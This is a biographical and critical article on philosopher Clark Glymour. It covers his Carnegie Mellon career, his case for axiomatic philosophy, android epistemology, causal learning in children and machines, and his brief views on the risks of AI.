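Glymour says the dean responded with a letter denouncing him for not handing out the standard course evaluation forms. He never used them, and his department page lists a 2003 draft called "Why the University Should Abolish Faculty Course Evaluations". He also proposed testing students before and after the university's compulsory writing course, with independent judges. The English department, which ran the course, rejected the idea.

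### San Diego and back

After five years as head, Glymour handed the role to Seidenfeld. He later grew restless and accepted an endowed chair at the University of California, San Diego. His wife, Alison Kost, hated San Diego and moved back to Pittsburgh, and he followed her after a year. Sieg, who was head by then, gave him his old job back.

UC San Diego objected to losing the holder of an endowed chair so soon, and Glymour agreed to teach there one quarter a year for three more years. For ten weeks each spring he taught in Pittsburgh on Monday, flew west that night, and flew back on Thursday night to teach in Pittsburgh on Friday.

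Glymour had three doctoral students in San Diego, David Danks, Mara Harrell and Joseph Ramsey, and all three eventually joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty. Danks became head of the department, Harrell ran its undergraduate programmes, and Ramsey worked on the causal search software. Glymour estimates that about two-thirds of the philosophy faculty were then his former students, and he understood why some colleagues were uneasy. He denies that this made him the department's dictator, and says that only Spirtes consistently agreed with him. Kelly and Scheines both published work on the limits of the group's methods, which lends his account some support.

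### Parental leave and retirement

Glymour succeeded Kadane as chair of the Faculty Senate with one project in mind, a semester's paid leave for new mothers and for fathers who were their child's main daily caregiver. Universities expect junior academics to publish most at the age when they are most likely to have small children, and he thought this put young women at a disadvantage.

A faculty committee and the Senate approved the leave policy, but it stalled in the administration. The last obstacle was the chief financial officer, who said he could not predict the cost. Glymour replied that each leave would mean a couple of courses not taught and, occasionally, a temporary replacement. By his own account, he then stood against the officer's closed door until the man signed.

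Glymour also introduced the Senate's recommendation for partner benefits, though he credits Kadane and Toby Davis with the work behind it. In the chair's address to the trustees, he urged them to oppose the Patriot Act, which he thought allowed the government to arbitrarily detain foreign colleagues such as Sieg.

Glymour retired on 1 September 2019, after 35 years at the university. Carnegie Mellon University's *Emeritus Faculty* page lists him as Alumni University Professor. The page also lists Dana Scott, who was on the committee that hired him.

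### How good was the department?

In his memoir, Glymour says that the department he left had the highest citation rate per faculty member of any American philosophy department, and that "objective criteria" had recently placed it ninth in the country. He guesses that over the previous decade it had raised more grant money than all other American philosophy departments combined. He doesn't name the ranking or give figures.

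The guess that the department won more grant money than all other philosophy departments combined is the least believable of these claims. The department did win large awards, including one for a national data analysis centre that it ran with Pittsburgh's medical school. But other philosophers were also raising large sums. One contributor to *philosophy that can be taken seriously by computer*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, pointed out that Alfred Mele had won a multi-million dollar grant for work on free will. Carnegie Mellon may have raised more than any other single department, but the larger claim needs financial records to support it.

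The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who founded a well-known ranking of philosophy departments by their reputation among philosophers, recalls calling Carnegie Mellon's idiosyncratic as a philosophy department "but very good at what it does" (Leiter 2011). Sprenger suggested that the department's members may have pioneered the now common practice of philosophers writing papers with scientists.

Glymour thought the department had won over scientists but lost philosophers. In October 2013 it held a workshop where scientists described uses of causal discovery in fields from ecology to autism research. As far as he knew, nobody came from the University of Pittsburgh's Department of History and Philosophy of Science, a quarter of a mile away.

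### Euclid against Socrates

Behind the hiring rule was a view of what philosophy is for. Glymour set it out in his 2018 interview with Marshall, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The way to judge a kind of philosophy is by what it produces.
2. "Euclidean" philosophy states assumptions, leaves some terms undefined if necessary, and derives consequences that other people can apply or test.
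3. "Socratic" philosophy looks for necessary and sufficient conditions for a concept, such as virtue, and tests each proposal with counterexamples.
4. Theories of both kinds are almost always wrong, but wrong Euclidean theories have led to better ones and to useful applications, and Socratic theories have produced nothing comparable.
5. Euclidean philosophy is therefore the more valuable kind.

Euclid's proofs don't use his definition of a point, yet his geometry was useful for centuries and precise enough for later geometries to improve on it. Newton never defined "quantity of matter". Glymour's other examples include Frank Ramsey's theory of rational decision, which economists still use, and David Lewis's logic of "what if" statements. Plato's *Meno*, by contrast, asks what virtue is, and philosophers still don't agree on a definition. Glymour allows that Socratic work can warn people against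 superficial definitions.

Leiter (2018), in *Carnegie-Mellon’s Clark Glymour interviewed*, reprinted the passage and called the interview "funny and opinionated". Glymour had already made a harsher version of the argument in a "manifesto" that he posted on a philosophy blog in December 2011, apparently in response to Leiter's remark about his department. He wrote that philosophers have four tools for working without experiments: opinion, logic, mathematics and computation. He said that most use only opinion, which they call "intuition", and compared this to walking on one's fingertips despite having good legs. He added that a university short of money could reasonably close a philosophy department that influenced nobody else, but not one that brought in a million dollars a year in grants, did work that other subjects used, and taught undergraduates well.

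The education writer Stephen Downes welcomed the manifesto, particularly its defence of the logical positivists. He credits them with contributions to computing and with a better moral outlook than Heidegger's or Sartre's. Philosophers who use mathematics were less pleased. In the comments on the blog post *formal philosophy is not parochial* (2011), one of them, Gabriele, called the division between formal and informal philosophy a false dichotomy. He argued that most analytic philosophy uses some formal apparatus, and that the useful question is whether a given tool helps with a given problem. Another, Hannes, replied that a vague distinction is still a distinction, but agreed that formal tools have no value in themselves. A third thought the manifesto would alienate philosophers who might have been sympathetic.

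The LessWrong contributor, who had written a dissertation under Spirtes and called Glymour a hero, found a conflict in the manifesto, where Glymour had also written that philosophy departments should shelter thinkers whose questions the scientists of the day cannot recognize. Such people are unlikely to win grants from committees of scientists, while philosophers such as Mele, whose work Glymour would probably not admire, win large ones. This objection works against using grants as a test of quality, but it does not affect the argument about Euclid and Socrates.

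Another contributor to the same discussion challenged the fourth premise. Someone usually has to restate a problem several times in words before anyone can turn it into mathematics, and much of philosophy consists of that work. Two examples from Glymour's own career, both Socratic by his own description, support this. His exchange with Christensen over bootstrap testing proceeded by definition and counterexample, and the problem of old evidence is itself a counterexample to a definition.

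Glymour can fairly reply that by 2013 he had not recommended *Theory and Evidence* to a student for decades, and he told Sprenger that he had recast its question as one about search. The causal work succeeded in the Euclidean way, because its algorithms and predictions follow from stated assumptions that never define "cause". But one of those assumptions, the Markov condition, grew out of earlier Socratic work, Reichenbach and Salmon's attempts to say what a common cause is.

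Glymour's choice of examples also favours his side, because he compares the greatest successes of axiomatic thinking, several of them in physics and mathematics, with typical conceptual analysis. Axioms alone guarantee little. Spinoza set out his *Ethics* in axioms and theorems on Euclid's model, but when Glymour tried as a teenager to put its proofs into mathematical notation, he could make nothing of them. He also told Marshall that none of today's "mathematical philosophy" is of practical use to science. He seems to value consequences that someone can check, and conceptual analysis can help to produce those.

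His complaint about training is easier to defend. He told Sprenger that most students of the philosophy of science learn a standard literature and then write a "book report" on some science as their thesis, without learning to program, write an algorithm or do more than elementary statistics. He based this on his experience at Pittsburgh and the many job applications he had read. The work he admires requires those technical skills, even though conceptual analysis is valuable too. By 2018 he was gloomier still, and told Marshall that a young person with his interests would do better to study statistics and machine learning.

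### Honours

Two American bodies, both often abbreviated as AAAS, have honoured Glymour. One of them, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, elected him in 2019 under philosophy, according to its website. Carnegie Mellon University's *Behrmann, Glymour, Trotter Elected to American Academy of Arts and Sciences* (2019) announced that April that he was one of more than 200 new members.

He is also a Fellow of the statistics section of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to European Forum Alpbach's *Dr. Clark GLYMOUR*, which gives no year. The list of newly elected fellows in Amstat News' *ASA Members Elected AAAS Fellows* (2026) shows that this section belongs to the Association, not the Academy.

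The Alpbach biography also lists a Guggenheim Fellowship, again without a year. Glymour has been a Fellow of the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford and has held the Romanell–Phi Beta Kappa Professorship. The Phi Beta Kappa Society awards this professorship each year to one philosopher, who gives three public lectures. The $5,000 Phi Beta Kappa award that Glymour says he gave to the university's children's school may have come from this professorship, although the stipend is now $7,500.

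In 2016 the journal *Synthese* published a special issue, "Causation, probability, and truth: the philosophy of Clark Glymour". Glymour answered the contributors in *Clark Glymour’s responses to the contributions to the Synthese special issue*. The *Synthese* papers he cites include one by Zhang and Spirtes on faithfulness and one by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn on old evidence.

Members of Carnegie Mellon's statistics department also nominated him to be a Fellow of the American Statistical Association. His memoir mentions only the nomination, and the Alpbach biography does not list him as a Fellow, so there is no good reason to credit him with the fellowship.

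## Android epistemology, IHMC and his views on artificial intelligence

Glymour has also long been a senior research scientist at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Pensacola. The computer scientist Kenneth Ford and two colleagues founded the institute at the University of West Florida in 1990. According to 850 Business Magazine's *Pensacola's Institute for Human and Machine Cognition*, the Florida Legislature made it an independent non-profit institute within the state university system in 2004. Its staff work on robotics, artificial intelligence and human performance.

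WordDisk's *Institute for Human and Machine Cognition* lists Glymour and the British computer scientist Patrick Hayes among the institute's early researchers. Hayes is best known for "naive physics", a project to write down in logic what any adult knows about everyday solids and liquids. Ford, Hayes and Glymour edited the collection *Android Epistemology* (1995) and later a second volume on the same theme. Glymour's Carnegie Mellon page lists two shorter pieces by the three, one on the field's prehistory and one on Ramon Lull, a medieval thinker who tried to mechanise reasoning.

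### What a machine could know

Android epistemology is Glymour's name for the study of how any possible machine, including a human being, could come to know things. He was using the phrase by 1987. Traditional epistemologists study what people know and what justifies their beliefs, and psychologists study how people learn. Android epistemology is the study of which learning procedures would succeed, in what kinds of world, for a learner with given senses and memory. An engineer wants a machine to be useful, even if it learns nothing, as with a thermostat. In android epistemology, a learning procedure too slow to be useful can still show that a machine could acquire some kind of knowledge.

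Glymour (2000) argues in *Android Epistemology for Babies* that people's intelligence lies in having learned what they know. He thought a machine with intelligence like ours should be able to learn to converse in any natural language from the data available to a child. No machine came close at the time, and today's language models meet only part of his standard. They converse fluently in many languages, but they learn from far more words than any child hears.

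Glymour borrows an example from Kevin Kelly to explain the difference between learning and just ending up with the right answer. An "Einstein machine" responds to its first hundred data points with E = mc, to the next hundred with E = mc³, and from then on with E = mc². It ends up with the right equation in our world, but it would give the same three answers in a world where a different equation was true. A real learner would find the true equation in that world too. Glymour thinks the difference is one of degree and depends on how many possible worlds a procedure can get right.

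An old argument, which Glymour traces to Plato's *Meno* and Sextus Empiricus, seems to show that no procedure can learn a general truth from particular observations, because however many black ravens a learner has seen, the next may be white. Glymour replies that this standard for learning is too strict, since it requires the learner to reach one final answer after finitely many observations and to be right in every possible world. A learner could instead say "all ravens are black" until it sees a white one, and "not all ravens are black" ever after. If it eventually sees every raven, it will at some point stop making mistakes, whichever claim is true. If all ravens are black, though, it will never know that it has reached that point.

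### Is artificial intelligence philosophy?

Glymour claimed in the title of a 1988 essay that "Artificial Intelligence is Philosophy". *Android Epistemology for Babies* gives a historical case for the connection. In 1928 the logical empiricist Rudolf Carnap tried to define objects, space and the senses, starting from whole momentary experiences and the recollection that two of them are similar. He also gave "fictional procedures" for constructing each thing he defined. Glymour says that Carnap realised he was writing a program. Carnap later taught Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and Glymour counts Hayes's naive physics as a descendant of Carnap's project.

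An obvious objection is that AI can grow out of philosophy without being philosophy. Physics did, and few people would now call it philosophy. Most current AI is also unlike Carnap's work, because Carnap stated his definitions explicitly, while the people who train a neural network often cannot say what concepts it uses.

Glymour could fairly answer that the question of how experience can yield knowledge is philosophical whoever works on it, but then the claim is about that question, not about what most AI researchers do. His own remarks support this distinction. In 2000 he called android epistemology the most ambitious aspect of AI, but wrote that he knew of no serious movement or funding for its central project, a computational theory of how a child learns about the world. He later told Marshall that computer science and statistics had increasingly taken over the study of scientific method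 by the 1980s.

### The frame problem

Glymour's 1987 comments on android epistemology were about "Cognitive Wheels", an essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In Dennett's story, a robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but it fails to work out that the bomb, which is also on the wagon, will come along. The designers then build a second robot to deduce all the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off when this robot has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb also destroys a third robot, which sits outside the room listing irrelevant consequences so that it can ignore them.

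Hayes and John McCarthy, another founder of AI, first stated the frame problem as a technical one about logic. A description of an action lists what the action changes, but a program that reasons by strict logic also needs statements of what stays the same. A robot with 20 possible actions in a world with 100 features could need nearly 2,000 of them, such as that opening the door does not move the table. Other researchers broadened this into the problem in Dennett's story, which is how a machine can pick out the few facts that matter to an action without checking all the others. Hayes resisted the change, but Glymour accepted it and restated the problem as how an android could feasibly acquire and use causal knowledge.

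His essay uses his daughter Madelyn as the example. As a baby she kicked and cried when she was hungry, but only the crying brought a parent. At night the lights came on before the parent arrived, but they did not cause the arrival. A learner that recorded only which events go together would link all of these. Glymour suggests that a baby android could do better in the following way:

1. It starts with a fairly small set of features and notes which go together, in what order, and whether its own actions produced them.
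2. From this it infers which features have no causal connection, which are connected through others, and which are connected more or less directly.
3. It forms new, more abstract features and repeats the procedure on them.
4. When it predicts the result of an action, it considers only the features that its causal knowledge connects to that action.

The fourth step reduces the robot's work. In a causal graph, an action can affect only the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows. If three of 100 variables lie downstream, the robot needs to work out only three effects and can treat the other 97 variables as unaffected. The graph for Dennett's robot would have an arrow from pulling the wagon to the position of its load, but none to the colour of the walls, so the robot would never consider the walls.

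The procedure is reliable only if no unnoticed common cause produces the associations the android observes. Glymour grants that there will often be such a cause, but thinks the android can find this out. It may discover a new feature that explains an association away, or change one of two associated features and find that the other stays the same.

This answers part of the problem well, since it explains how a machine that already has a causal graph can ignore almost everything. It helps less with where the graph's variables come from. Someone has to choose the first small set of features, and that choice is much of the difficulty. The proposal also does little to address exceptions. A robot that has learned that pulling moves a wagon may still wrongly predict that it can move one chained to a wall, and such exceptions are endless. Glymour does not claim to have solved everything. He writes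 that Madelyn somehow put together a coherent body of causal knowledge, and "I haven't a clue as to how."

In a related argument about free will, Glymour told Marshall that a learner must tacitly believe that its actions influence what follows, because knowing which events are interventions helps greatly in identifying causes. If it believed that some third thing caused both its actions and their apparent results, it would have no reason to plan or explore. The argument is about what learners need to assume, and Glymour himself does not believe in free will in the traditional sense of choices that escape physics. He calls the links between biology, consciousness and the sense of autonomy perhaps the hardest question in science.

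### Children and the blicket detector

*Android Epistemology for Babies* was a response to a book by the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff. They held that young children learn about the world much as scientists do, by forming theories and revising them. Glymour liked the idea but noted that they gave no account of the algorithms children might use. He and Gopnik proposed causal Bayes nets as the missing mathematics, and worked with David Sobel and Laura Schulz to test the proposal. The resulting article, "Causal learning mechanisms in very young children", was published in 2001.

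The experiments used a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on it. An assistant secretly controls the box, and neither children nor adults guess this. The experimenter told three- and four-year-olds that "blickets make the machine go", showed them one of two sequences, and asked whether each block was a blicket.

| Task | What the children saw | Said A was a blicket | Said B was a blicket |
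|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | A alone: on. B alone: off. A and B together, twice: on | 96% | 41% |
| Two causes | A alone, three times: on. B alone, three times: off, on, on | 97% | 81.5% |

The design rules out simple counting as an explanation. In both tasks the machine came on in all three of A's trials and in two of B's three, so a child who only counted would judge B the same way in both. The pattern of trials differs, however. In the first task, B makes no difference once A's presence is fixed. With A on the box, the machine plays whether or not B is there, and without A it stays silent. The PC algorithm uses this kind of conditional independence to delete a link.

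Thirty-month-olds had to choose one block as the blicket. They chose A 78% of the time in the one-cause task and 47% in the two-cause task. A third experiment tested whether children were thinking about causes or just attaching a word to a block. The experimenter put B on the machine, with no effect, and removed it. She then put A on, which started the music, and added B beside it. When she asked "Can you make it stop?", three- and four-year-olds removed only A 75% of the time, although they had never seen removing a block stop the machine.

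These results are good evidence that very young children draw causal conclusions from patterns and can act on them in new ways. They are weaker evidence for the causal Bayes net model in particular. The one-cause task has only four trials, too few for any ordinary statistical test to establish independence, so the model needs the extra assumption that children treat each trial as if it stood for many. The researchers also acknowledged that an older theory, in which learners strengthen or weaken associations as outcomes surprise them, fits the results if the associations are interpreted as causal.

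Sobel, Gopnik and Joshua Tenenbaum later found a result that was harder for the older theory to explain. Three- and four-year-olds saw A and B set off the machine together, and then saw A tested alone. When A did not set it off, they always said that B was a blicket. When A did, they said so only 31% of the time. The children had changed their minds about B on a trial without B. The standard associative model does not allow this, although a modified version does.

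The age at which children can do this is uncertain. McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues (2009), in *Cue Competition Effects and Young Children's Causal and Counterfactual Inferences*, used the same kind of machine and found such effects at five to six but not at four. In most experiments of this kind, a person starts the events, which may hide limits in what young children infer when nobody acts. According to a more favourable entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children were predicted to infer causal structure as the mathematics prescribes, and the prediction proved correct "to a remarkable degree".

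Glymour extended the approach to adults and patients with brain damage in *The Mind's Arrows* (Glymour 2001), which also proposed new experiments to distinguish between rival theories of causal judgement. By 2018 he had stopped following the results.

### Do autonomous machines need causal models?

When Marshall asked whether Glymour's approach would be the key to AI, Glymour said that causal graphs and algorithms for learning them would have "an important role" in machines that learn and act in new circumstances and report discoveries. He said machine learning had concentrated on recognition and on forecasting without interventions, and "truly autonomous machines will need to do much more than that." He referred Marshall to an essay he had written about an android among the asteroids, whose name he remembered as Angela, though it is Andrea in the published version.

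For space exploration, Glymour worked with Joseph Ramsey and collaborators at NASA's Ames centre on identifying minerals from the light they reflect. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, an algorithm adapted from a Bayes-net search recognised the most common classes of carbonates at least as reliably as human experts.

The leading AI agents of 2026 run on large language models, which developers train to predict text and then reward for completing tasks, normally without giving them a causal graph or a program like PC for finding one. Their success counts against the view that engineers must build causal graphs into an autonomous machine. Glymour's answer to Marshall can be read as stating this view, but it can also mean only that such a machine must know what causes what, and the agents' success doesn't refute that weaker claim.

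A distinction in Glymour's earlier paper *Learning Causes* helps to explain why. He points out that Pavlov's dogs only watched, so they could not tell whether the bell caused dinner, dinner caused the bell, or something else caused both. An animal that gets food by pressing a lever does learn a cause, because the pressing is its own action. An agent rewarded for completing tasks is like the animal with the lever. Its training text also contains a great deal that people have learned about causes, including reports of experiments. It could therefore acquire causal knowledge without anyone writing a graph. Gopnik, Glymour and their colleagues meant Bayes nets to describe what children work out about causes, however their brains do it, and did not suppose that children have graphs in their heads. Bayes nets could describe what a neural network learns in the same way.

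A language model can supply the direction of an arrow that independence tests leave open, such as the one from smoking to stained fingers. But it may be repeating what people have written, and a test made up of familiar examples cannot show whether it can discover causes that nobody yet knows. For a newly measured gene there may be nothing to recall, and the model has to work from data and experiments. In 2024 the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still described language models as having difficulty with causal tasks, though that judgement predates current systems. Researchers also continue to improve specialised methods, as Jahn, Eberhardt and their colleagues did with the PC algorithm in 2026. It is sensible to use language models to propose variables and likely arrows, and to check these proposals with tests on data.

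### Power, weapons and viruses

In brief comments to Marshall on the dangers of AI, Glymour said that it spreads convenience and reliability irresistibly and "localizes power terribly". He predicted that nations will build autonomous weapons, and said that people have used every kind of weapon ever invented. Machines that can recognise individuals by face, gait and location would make autonomous war drones feasible. He expected that the United States could already build them and was holding back only for political reasons, but said he did not know. He also said that the Chinese authorities would be able to know a resident's every move without intruding.

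In all these cases the danger comes from people, usually governments, who use obedient machines for their own purposes. This differs from the fear that an AI system will pursue its own aims against its makers' wishes. The two problems need different remedies, because a drone that follows orders perfectly solves the second but makes the first worse. Glymour came closest to expressing the second worry when he said he hoped that autonomous machines would all be "nicer, wiser people than some of we humans are", and added "but I am not optimistic." He did not say what he thought might go wrong.

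He also doubted that AI was the greatest danger. He thought many sophisticated laboratories could synthesise the smallpox virus, which has about 180,000 base pairs of DNA. Scientists had already synthesised the polio virus, and he asked whether smallpox, or an Ebola virus that spreads through the air, would soon follow. He added that androids would not be infected.
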